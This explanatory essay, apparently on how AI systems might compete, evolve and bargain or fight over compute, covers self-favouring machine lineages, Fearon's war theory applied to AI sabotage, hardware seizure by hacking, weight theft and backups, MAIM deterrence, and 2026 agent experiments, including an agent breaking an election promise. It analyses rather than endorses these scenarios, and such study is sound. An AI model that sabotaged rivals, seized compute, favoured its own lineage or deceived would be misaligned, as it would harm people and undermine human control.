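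Ely and Szentes conclude that any shortfall in transparency, however small, makes zero consumption the economy's only stable equilibrium. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how quickly an economy would get there. In the example, the slightly greedy software needs about 930 rounds to grow from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If the readings were ten times more accurate, the fastest-growing alteration would need about 92,000 rounds. If a round lasts a year, better inspection gives people a great deal of time, even though it doesn't make the economy stable.

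The proof also requires errors to become gradually rarer near their limit. If every error up to 0.1 is equally likely, software that makes 1 per cent too many machines is detected 5 per cent of the time. That software shrinks by about 4 per cent a round, so the efficient economy survives.

Two further assumptions are harder to defend for present AI systems. In the model, people can't change the software, and every machine leaves the factory with its maker's software installed. But a new processor comes without an AI system, and its owner chooses what to run on it. An AI system that favoured its own lineage would have to influence or bypass that choice. It might do this by helping to train its successor, which Ely and Szentes mention as a present-day example of machines making machines.

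The model also assumes that people keep supplying all the electricity even when they get nothing for it. A government whose citizens were going hungry would probably cut the power well before their consumption reached zero. Because the model leaves out governments and any collective decision to switch the machines off, it is best read as a warning about relying on prices alone.

### Which ways of copying allow evolution

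The altered machines in this model appear by accident, but they could spread just as well if a company had built them on purpose. Selection among existing lineages can happen without new mutations, but evolution over many generations requires them, because new heritable differences have to arise in each generation.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think current trends may soon produce such systems, which could evolve much faster than animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, they could pass on what they had learned and improve their own design instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria, which can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated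 species. A language model could similarly work out which ability it lacked and find code for it online.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested which ways of copying a language model allow evolution. Most of his experiments used tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights.

| What a parent passes on | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of its weights | Copying a file | It multiplies but can't evolve |
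| A short program that trains the next model | Training a tiny model | Selection greatly improved copying |
| Its weights, with random changes | Copying a file | Populations died out, stopped changing or improved only slightly |
| Text it has written, as training data | About two days on an H200 chip for a small real model | The child learned only part of what its parent knew |
| Its weights and a changing set of training text | One round of further training | Not tested |

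In the second method, the parent writes out a program, and running the program trains a child that can write out the program in turn. Any mistakes in the writing are mutations. Hintze gave each of 100 such models 40 trillion operations to train itself and produce offspring, so a model that needed fewer operations could have more offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent.

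An earlier experiment shows how selecting for low resource use can go wrong. Hintze chose parents only by how few resources their training had used, regardless of whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that had barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

Copying weights with random changes takes far fewer resources, but most changes that had any effect broke the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Twelve others survived because a mutation had disabled the line of code that made the changes. From then on they copied themselves perfectly, which protected them from harmful mutations but ended their evolution.

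Hintze ran a more realistic test with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in ordinary use. The child model trained on 2 billion tokens of the parent's text and learned to reproduce the copying program almost perfectly, but on standard tests it kept only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. Training 100 better children, on 10 billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on one high-end gaming graphics card.

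Hintze concludes that small, specialised models could evolve today, but that large, capable ones are not on course to do so. Copying a model and training it further remains untested, which is an important gap because developers already make new versions this way.

### Evolution through instructions

An AI agent can also inherit its instructions, which take almost no effort to copy or change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran 20 agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave each slightly different instructions. The agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

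In one market, each wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The other market had no penalty for mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token they wrote. At first, agents wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average was 160 tokens, accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent, and the surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory".

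In the market that charged for tokens, the descendants of one original agent made up 93 per cent of the final population on average. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, the largest family averaged 32 per cent. The agents couldn't have planned for one family to dominate, because they never learned the payment rules.

The experiment is very simple, and a real customer would soon stop paying for a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. But charging for compute could have the same effect on work that nobody checks. Because careful work usually takes more compute, this pressure grows as compute becomes scarcer.

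### Breeding or wild evolution

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. AI systems vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and he thinks competition between companies and countries will favour ruthless systems.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), object that dogs also meet these conditions, and people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, release and retire, so AI systems resemble farm animals more than wild ones. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, because an army could breed them to kill, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

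Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes. They also don't think it matters much that developers can't see how their models work inside, since farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without understanding genes. But they agree that the results could be very dangerous if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money.

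Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry responds that ecosystem scenarios are further away than their paper suggests.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also note that models have already copied themselves in experiments, and they think this could allow a move to uncontrolled evolution. But those experiments copied the weights exactly, and according to Hintze's results, such copies can spread but can't evolve unless something else about them changes.

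The reply about testing is stronger, and both the market model and the arithmetic experiment support it. In each, people or their rules decide which systems multiply, but the outcome is bad because the selection misses something important. Selection by people works well for aircraft because a crash is obvious and investigators can usually find the cause. It is likely to work less well for an AI system that does poor work in ways that are hard to notice, or that favours its own lineage by 1 per cent.

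Neither side offers a way to measure how close an AI system is to uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable limits at which regulators would step in. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models human and AI populations together, acknowledges that its main quantities are hard to estimate. In its model, copies act independently. The model also omits selection by the organisations that develop AI systems, which is the main point of the domestication objection.

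Ownerless agents are the AI systems most likely to evolve without supervision, but they would have little compute. Even a group with 10,000 H100s would have less than 0.02 per cent of the world's AI compute, and with a growth advantage of 0.5 a year, it would need at least 17 years to reach half. Models that companies have bred already run on most of the hardware, and a company that selects a harmful trait by mistake can spread it across its whole fleet with the next update.

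## Predicting when AI systems would bargain over resources and when they would fight

A lineage that grows more slowly than its rivals could try to take or destroy their hardware instead of accepting a shrinking share. Whether it would do so depends partly on what it could get by negotiating. States face the same choice, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of it.

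Fearon starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. Whoever wins, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting. To explain a war between rational parties, one therefore has to show what stopped them from finding a deal that both preferred, not just that one of them expected to gain.

### The range of deals that beat fighting

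Suppose two lineages, A and B, both want the same stock of chips. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and fighting costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the stock's value. A can then expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a fight and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer a deal that gives A a share *x* of the chips if

$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

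If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stock by fighting, then fighting is worth 50 per cent of the stock to A and 30 per cent to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent is better for both than fighting. The range is 20 points wide because the two losses add up to 20 per cent, so smaller losses from fighting leave fewer acceptable deals.

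The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble. An AI system whose goal required nearly all the chips would break this assumption, because it might prefer a 60 per cent chance of getting all the chips to a guaranteed 65 per cent share of them.

### Three reasons a deal can fail

Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose A doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 2 per cent or 30 per cent, and thinks both equally likely. B would accept a demand for 62 per cent in either case, but would accept a demand for 90 per cent only if its losses would be 30 per cent. If A demands 90 per cent, it has an even chance of getting it and an even chance of a fight, which is worth 50 per cent to A. That averages 70 per cent, so A does better by demanding 90 per cent and risking war than by demanding 62 per cent.

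B can't solve this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. A side can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI system that relied on a security flaw its rival didn't know about would have the same problem, since revealing the flaw would let the rival fix it.

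A deal can also fail because one side can't be trusted to keep it. Suppose the chips yield something of value every year, and each year counts for δ times as much as the one before. A's chance of winning a fight is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂ from next year on. In Fearon's model, B attacks immediately if

$$\delta p_2-p_1>c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where *c*<sub>B</sub> is now measured in years of the chips' full yield. If δ is 0.9, A's present chance is 40 per cent and fighting would cost B one year's yield, B attacks if A's chance will rise above about 46 per cent. It does so even if A offers it everything this year, because A will demand much more next year and can't credibly promise not to. B isn't afraid that A will attack later. It is afraid of the deals it will have to accept.

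Shares of AI hardware can shift that fast. Suppose A has 40 per cent of the two lineages' chips, and its fleet grows 4.5-fold in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, while B's triples. The two fleets are then equal. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the chips, A's chance has risen from 40 to 50 per cent, which is enough to make B attack. A could prevent the attack by letting B have a tenth of the fleet that A expected to own, which would hold A's chance at 45 per cent. A would have to do this before it became stronger, since a promise to hand over chips later would be no easier to believe. The model exaggerates the danger somewhat because it gives A all the bargaining power from the second year on.

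The third possible reason for fighting is that some goods can't be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing, because the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem, because a lottery prevents a fight only if the loser will accept the result.

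These problems are much smaller where someone can enforce agreements. Companies can sue over a broken contract, and an owner can reassign machines among its own agents. Fearon's theory therefore applies mainly to AI systems working for rival states and to ownerless agents. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the theory to states and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

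### Turning shares of resources into chances of winning

The bargaining range depends on *p*, which nobody can observe directly. Economists estimate it with a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's resources into its chance of winning. The most common version, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares with an alternative, is

$$p=\frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m+C_2^m}$$

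where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the resources that the two sides commit to the contest and *m* determines how much an advantage counts. The table shows what happens when one side has 60 per cent of the resources and fighting costs each side 10 per cent.

| Exponent *m* | Stronger side's chance of winning | Share for the stronger side that beats fighting for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 45–65% |
| 1 | 60% | 50–70% |
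| 2 | 69% | 59–79% |
| 4 | 84% | 74–94% |

Two sides can agree on how many chips each has and still fight because they disagree about the exponent. If the stronger side believes the exponent is 4 and the weaker side believes it is 1, the stronger side wants at least 74 per cent and the weaker side wants at least 30 per cent. These demands add up to 104 per cent, so no split can satisfy both.

The formula counts only resources committed to the contest. A lineage with 60 per cent of the chips may use nearly all of them to serve customers, and diverting them would cost it income.

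Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(C_2-C_1)}}$$

If *k* is 0.04, a side with 60 units against 40 has a 69 per cent chance of winning. If both sides triple their resources, that chance rises to 92 per cent, although their shares haven't changed. If the stock of AI chips triples every year, growth alone could therefore upset a stable balance.

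The two formulas also differ on whether both sides can stay unarmed. With the ratio formula, if neither side has committed anything, either can win the whole prize with the smallest effort, so both always prepare to fight. With the difference formula, a small effort brings only a small gain, and both may decide it isn't worth the effort. Hirshleifer thinks the difference formula fits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and exhausted victors. A lineage that keeps copies of its weights in several countries has such hiding places.

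### What evidence could settle the exponent

According to *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011), the exponent measures how noisy a contest is. When it is near zero, the outcome is a lottery in which resources barely matter. As it grows without limit, the side with more resources becomes certain to win.

History gives only a rough idea of the figure. One of the two main data sets covers battles from 1600 to 1989, but the historians who scored factors such as morale already knew who had won. Commanders also send reinforcements or give up depending on how a battle is going, so the size of a force can be a result of the battle's course as well as a cause of it. Jia and Skaperdas describe a study of these battles by Rotte and Schmidt, which found that troop numbers, leadership, morale and surprise mattered throughout the period, but that better technology had no clear effect.

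Experiments with AI agents could avoid some of these problems. A researcher could give two teams of agents unequal compute budgets, choosing at random which team gets more, and have each attack the other's network. If *p* is the share of contests that the richer team wins, the exponent is

$$m=\frac{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}{\ln\left(C_1/C_2\right)}$$

Suppose two systems have budgets of 60 and 40. If the one with the larger budget wins 60 of 100 contests, the estimated exponent is 1, with a range of about 0 to 2. If it wins 84, the estimate is about 4, with a range of roughly 3 to 6. A hundred contests could therefore distinguish an exponent of 1 from 4, but not from 1.5. The estimate would also apply only to the kind of contest tested, since breaking into a network may depend on one lucky discovery, while a price war may depend almost entirely on who has more money.

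### How much it matters who attacks

A system's chance of winning can also depend on whether it attacks or defends. In the table, the ratio formula has an exponent of 1, A has 60 per cent of the resources and the costs are still 10 per cent.

| Advantage | A's chance if A attacks | A's chance if B attacks | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 50–70% |
| Defender's resources count double | 43% | 75% | 33–85% |
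| Attacker's resources count double | 75% | 43% | None |

In the last row, A must get at least 65 per cent to refrain from attacking and B must get at least 47 per cent, which adds up to 112 per cent. Both would still prefer a peaceful split to a war, but neither can trust the other not to strike first. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Expecting many future dealings doesn't help the gunslingers, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate.

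Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of workable deals.

### Applying the theory to each resource

Chips break easily, which makes conquest unattractive. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but the fight would destroy half the value of the disputed chips. Fighting is then worth 30 per cent of the original value to A and 20 per cent to B, so any deal giving A between 30 and 80 per cent is better for both.

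Sabotage differs from seizure because the attacker doesn't need the rival's chips to stay intact. A lineage with 40 units of compute against a rival's 60 could destroy half the rival's fleet and end up with 57 per cent of what remained. If each side's chance of winning a later fight were proportional to its compute raised to the fourth power, the attacker's chance would rise from 16 to 76 per cent. The fragility of chips therefore discourages seizing them but makes destroying them more attractive. It doesn't discourage seizure by hacking, because an intruder who takes over the scheduling software can use the chips until the owner cuts the power. High-bandwidth memory is attached to the processors, so it would be captured or destroyed with them.

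A captured fab would soon stop without its suppliers and the engineers who maintain its machines. Destroying one would slow the growth of everyone's hardware for years, which would help whoever already had the largest stock. Fabs are also hard to concede. Fearon notes that a party may refuse to give up something that would make its rival stronger in the next dispute, as Finland refused to cede islands to the Soviet Union in 1939. He finds that this can cause a war only if the smallest possible transfer shifts the balance of power sharply. Rivals could transfer chips a few at a time but not a fab, so they would find it easier to divide a fab's output than its ownership.

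AI systems have little reason to fight openly over data, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. But a buyer can keep a copy of any data it returns, so two parties that don't trust each other may argue over who sends their files first.

Weights can also be copied, which weakens the comparison with the gunslingers. A lineage with backups can lose every data centre it uses and still exist, so it can retaliate or resume negotiations later if it finds new hardware. But stealing a rival's weights can shift the balance of power suddenly and without any visible build-up, which worsens both the information problem and the commitment problem.

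### When a hoard looks like a threat

Stockpiling chips is a sensible defence for a party that may lose its suppliers, especially because replacing them takes years. But the same chips could train a more powerful model or run attacks, so a rival may respond by stockpiling too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Fearon objects that the dilemma doesn't explain a war by itself, because frightened parties could still negotiate.

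AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of how the fear could lead to an attack. In its scenario, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. American officials then begin unjustified sabotage.

An observer can partly tell the two purposes apart by the stock's size and location. If 10 per cent of chips fail each year, spares equal to 30 per cent of the fleet would cover about three years of failures, so a reserve as large as the fleet is hard to explain as spares. Chips in a warehouse without power look like spares, while chips wired together in one building could train a large model.

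Even a defensive hoard of chips can alarm a rival. At recent growth rates, the hoard loses most of its share of the world total within a year, so the rival might conclude that the hoarder expects a conflict soon.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) models states at war and finds that once attackers have the advantage, increasing it further tends to reduce spending on arms, because being the attacker then matters more than having a slightly larger force. If the same applied to AI systems, they would have less reason to stockpile chips and more reason to strike early.

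### Sabotage of data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They might start by secretly degrading the rival's training runs, then launch cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to dominate the others. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends clear warnings about what would trigger each step, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to recognise harmless projects.

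In Fearon's terms, MAIM relies on the threat of preventive war to make a rising power limit its own growth. The threat can work only if rivals can see the growth in time and stop it.

AI Frontiers doubts that states can see how far a rival has progressed. Chips and buildings are visible from outside, but better algorithms are not. DeepSeek's R1, developed with much less infrastructure than American laboratories used, surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress might also be too fast or too scattered to follow. An unsure state may attack first because it expects its rival to reason the same way. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise treats it as a key assumption that states can detect a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds systems smarter than people. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical.

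*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM has an advantage over a race because mutual deterrence slows both sides, while a race speeds both up. But it warns that developers may eventually not need large data centres, as software improves and they learn to spread training over many sites. If they also protected their projects against hacking, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and using those could lead to nuclear war.

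Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival gained a permanent lead. They argue that the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and that the right measures can turn it into stable deterrence. This is a good reason to adopt the measures, but it doesn't show that they would be enough.

Rapid hardware growth also makes sabotage less effective. If a fleet grows 4.5-fold a year and an attack destroys a tenth of it, new deliveries replace the loss in about 26 days. Replacing half the fleet takes five and a half months. To have a lasting effect, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly, hit the one site that could train the largest model, or cut off the supply of new chips. Even then, backups would protect the model weights.

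### Whether AI systems could inspect each other's code or merge

AI systems might be better than states at making believable promises, because a program can in principle show its code to another program, while a person has no way to prove what they intend. If two systems can each confirm that the other will keep a deal as long as its partner does, they don't need a court to enforce it.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI system might change its own goals to become a better negotiating partner, for instance by making itself value keeping promises for its own sake. This would help only if others could at least partly observe its goals. But the same method would also make threats and blackmail more believable.

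The two systems could go further and merge. In the first example, A could expect 50 per cent of the chips' value from fighting and B 30 per cent. If they instead built a single successor that devoted 60 per cent of the chips to A's goal and 40 per cent to B's, both would be 10 percentage points better off. After the merger, there would be no separate systems, so one could not outgrow the other and demand a new deal.

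Present AI systems are far from able to bargain or fight over resources. Their behaviour comes from billions of weights, which nobody can read to find out whether a system will keep a promise. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, expects this difficulty to make information failures especially likely between AI systems and people. He cites differences in how people and AI systems analyse information as another cause, though these might matter less between two similar models.

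Inspection would be risky even with better tools, because a rival allowed to examine the weights could copy them. It would therefore have to happen on a machine that both sides trusted. A would also need to know that the inspected model was the one in charge, and that B had no other copies working on a different plan. In Ely and Szentes's market model, slightly inaccurate inspection let greedy software spread, which suggests that small errors could matter over time.

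Even in a merger, each side would have a reason to exaggerate its strength to get more weight for its own goal. One side might also have to hand over its chips before it could confirm that the successor was built as agreed. Any companies or states that own the systems would have to approve the merger too. Code inspection could make some conflicts between advanced AI systems easier to avoid, but so far it gives little reason to expect peace.

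### A battle royale or an ecosystem

Two written scenarios show how much predictions about bargaining and fighting depend on assumptions about resources. In one, flawed early AI systems all fight one another, each trying to fill the world with its own favourite product. Every system must eventually defeat humanity and all the others, so its chance of winning is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of competitors.

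Suppose a system's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year. If the number of competitors grows by half each year, waiting six years raises the system's chance of final success to almost 6 per cent, so it waits. If the number triples each year, waiting one year lowers that chance to 0.7 per cent, so the system attacks immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. In this scenario, many weak systems would attack and fail, which would at least warn people of the danger.

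This scenario assumes that only one system can win and that new competitors keep appearing whether or not there is hardware for them. Fearon's argument undermines the first assumption, because a system that wants paperclips and one that wants pencils could divide the raw materials. The scenario includes the caveat that there would be few competitors if each needed an enormous facility, as frontier models roughly do today.

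The other scenario is an ecosystem of AI systems. Competing companies let AI systems invest money, run firms and design machines, because requiring human approval would slow the companies down. The AI systems create many specialised successors, which trade with partners they only partly trust and gradually control more of the world's resources. Nobody controls the ecosystem, and studying any single system reveals little about how the ecosystem will develop.

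This scenario requires hardware to spread far beyond the large data centres and cooperation to bring more benefit than theft. At present, five companies own most AI compute and one company makes all the EUV machines, so a few owners and governments could still cut off most participants. Robots that could build chips in many places would change that. But an ecosystem with thousands of members would still need some way to enforce deals, because any member that was falling behind would have the same reason to attack as B.

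## Checking the predictions against experiments with AI agents

A shortage could lead AI systems to crowd each other out, trade, form alliances or attack. In 2026, several research groups tested this by giving AI agents something scarce to share. The experiments are small and most of the resources are invented, but they show how current models behave when there isn't enough for everyone.

### Overloading a resource without meaning to

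In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents share a resource that could serve between one and six of them at once. In each round, every agent either requested a unit or held back, without talking to the others. If the requests were within capacity, the agents that made them gained a point and the rest lost one. If there were too many requests, the resource overloaded and the agents that held back gained the point instead.

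The agents use six small language models with 124 to 410 million weights. Each model reads how many agents requested a unit in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Followers tend to request a unit when their model predicts there will be room, and anti-followers tend to do the opposite. Johnson's more advanced agents run on different models and learn to shift between these two tendencies. The most advanced also join groups of agents with a similar tendency. He compared these agents with simple ones that flip a coin weighted so that their average demand equals the capacity.

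When capacity is below about half the population, the learning agents overload the resource more often than the coin-flippers do. Above that level, they overload it less often, and almost never when capacity is plentiful. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms. He recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, and a mix of models that learn if the cars share five.

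With a capacity of one, the most advanced agents overload the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, whereas the coin-flippers would do so in 26 per cent. Yet the followers among these advanced agents win 84.2 per cent of the time, because an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource. A request can succeed in at most 8.5 per cent of rounds, so followers must win at least three quarters of all rounds by holding back. They score well because they expect the resource to be overloaded, but they get very little of it.

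Johnson explains the effect of groups through the variance of demand, which measures how widely demand swings from round to round. If the members of a group always act alike, the group's contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of its size. For independent groups, these contributions add up:

$$3^2+3^2+1^2=19,\qquad 3^2+4^2=25,\qquad 6^2+1^2=37,\qquad 7^2=49$$

The most advanced agents usually split into two groups of three, with one agent on its own, and sometimes into groups of three and four. Without groups, six or seven agents could end up acting alike, making the swings much larger. In the runs with 15 agents, forming groups cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40 per cent of the population, but increased them by 8.9 points when capacity was 67 per cent.

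The variance can't be the whole explanation. With a capacity of one, at least two agents make requests in 91.5 per cent of rounds, so average demand is well above capacity. Smaller swings around such an average would normally make overloads more common. Johnson's other, simpler explanation for the crossover is that the opposing groups have to fit inside the capacity. If two groups of three always do the opposite of each other, three or four agents make requests in every round, which always overloads a capacity of one or two but never a capacity of four or more.

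The threshold of one half comes partly from the experiment's design. Johnson spread the agents evenly between following and opposing their predictions and rewarded both choices equally, so about half of them tend to make requests. The threshold would probably be higher if most agents badly needed the resource. At high capacity, the group-forming agents get good results but leave some of the capacity unused. With a capacity of five, they request three or four units, while the coin-flippers request five on average and overload the resource in 36 per cent of rounds.

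A month earlier, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reported 43 runs of a similar game with larger commercial models. When four agents shared two units, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 per cent, and agents flipping fair coins would have done so in 31 per cent.

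The runs also varied in other ways, such as the personalities described in the prompts, so greater ability may not have caused the difference. Personalities had a much larger effect. When three agents shared one unit, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic ones in 89 per cent. Two units for four agents is also the ratio at which Johnson's populations perform about equally well, so results from the larger models provide little evidence about his crossover.

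The figure for large models is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Mori and Johnson class 19 of the 20 agents in the large models' four-agent runs as a type that, on average, took part in an overload in only about a fifth of rounds. But overloading a capacity of two takes at least three of the four agents, so if overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54 per cent of rounds.

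### Deals, coalitions and loans

Agents that can talk have other ways to handle a shortage. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gives five coding agents a single machine to share. Each agent must rebuild a program without seeing its code, so it needs machine time to find out what the program does. Each agent starts with 1,000 credits and has 25 minutes for each task. Before each turn on the machine, the agents say how long they want and place bids. They can then exchange private messages before voting on the order.

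Kumar and colleagues tested eight models and used AI judges to classify the agents' behaviour in more than 1,500 records of their work. The newer large models made deals that lasted beyond a single round. With Z.AI's GLM-5.3, agents formed or kept up coalitions in 27 per cent of rounds and traded favours in 18 per cent. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 did neither and mostly relied on simple rules, such as letting the shortest job go first.

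Some agents gave up a better turn to keep an earlier promise. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". When GLM-5.3 agents could remember only the current round, the coalitions and favours disappeared, presumably because neither side remembered which favours were owed. In 2 to 6 per cent of rounds with three of the models, coalitions also shut out other agents whose requests were just as good.

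In another test, one GLM-5.3 agent started with 1,500 credits instead of 1,000. It won the first turn in 45 per cent of rounds while it had most of its money, but in only 11 per cent once it had less than a third left. Overall, it won the first turn in 34 per cent of rounds, compared with the 20 per cent that an equal split among five agents would give. The extra money gave the agent an advantage, but the agent used it up early. With some other models, the advantage lasted.

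Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these deals help the group as a whole. Taking turns may save the agents from constant bidding, but it may also keep the machine from the agent that needs it most. Some coalitions broke down into bidding wars late in a run. The researchers think their experimental design may be partly responsible, because the reports that agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that had failed.

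Agents have also traded without being told to. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models into each of 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days. An agent starts with 38 units of energy, uses 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and drops out when its energy reaches zero. It can gain 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but only three puzzles are available each day. The software lets agents send each other energy, but the prompt contains no instruction to trade, lend or cooperate.

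In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers and 18 loans. Thirty-four of the transfers went to agents that had less than the next day's charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough to cover it. In two worlds, the agents made no transfers. Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any puzzles, where the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing. They take this as a sign that trade requires some productive work, though one world is weak evidence.

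The average transfer was small, about 1.6 units, or half of what an agent pays per day. The agents earned 944 units from puzzles but spent about 1,470 on calls to their models, so lending in these worlds mostly postponed failure. On average they lasted 11 days, while an agent that did nothing could have lasted 12.

The most useful result comes from varying who controlled the work. In half of the main worlds, the agents elected one of their number to assign the puzzles. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and software assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the winner real control raised an index of inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, and elected agents gave themselves more of the work. But puzzles went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest wait for work was shorter. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won the election, gave the puzzles to others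 and later admitted breaking its promise.

In four further worlds, energy was displayed but had no effect, and no agent dropped out. The agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered, but they still competed over the puzzles. An owner whose agents never run out of compute might therefore still see them compete for the best tasks.

### Who keeps running when there is less work

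A larger model costs more to run, so a shortage might favour small ones. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tested this with five agents that pay energy for every token they write. Three run on models with about 4 billion weights, one has 8 billion and one has 9 billion. The cost of a call is

$$\text{cost}=0.015\,T\sqrt{S}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of weights. Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions and stop when they have none left, unless another agent donates some. The researchers first offered 12 questions a round and then cut this to 6. They told the agents either to maximise their own energy or to maximise the group's. The table gives the average number of rounds, out of 30, in which each agent was active.

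| Agents' goal | Model | 12 questions a round | 6 questions a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own energy | Each small model | 30 | 30 |
| Own energy | 8 billion weights | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Own energy | 9 billion weights | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Group's energy | Small models, average | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| Group's energy | 8 billion weights | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Group's energy | 9 billion weights | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The small models kept going, and the larger two were active for fewer rounds on average. But the largest model lasted a little longer under scarcity when the agents were working for themselves. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so this may be chance.

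The shortage was also mild. Five agents that each took one question at a time still had six to choose from, so none had to go without. Only the best-paid work became scarce, because the number of hard questions fell from four to two.

The large models' trouble comes partly from the formula that sets how much energy each token uses. The largest model uses 1.5 times as much per token as a small one. When Hansen and colleagues took size out of the formula, all five agents ran for all 30 rounds. But this also halved the energy per token for the small models and cut it by two thirds for the largest, which made it easier for every agent to keep running. Even then, the largest model used more than twice as much energy in total as any small one, because it wrote more tokens. On the internet or in a laboratory, a larger model might make up for this by doing work that small ones can't.

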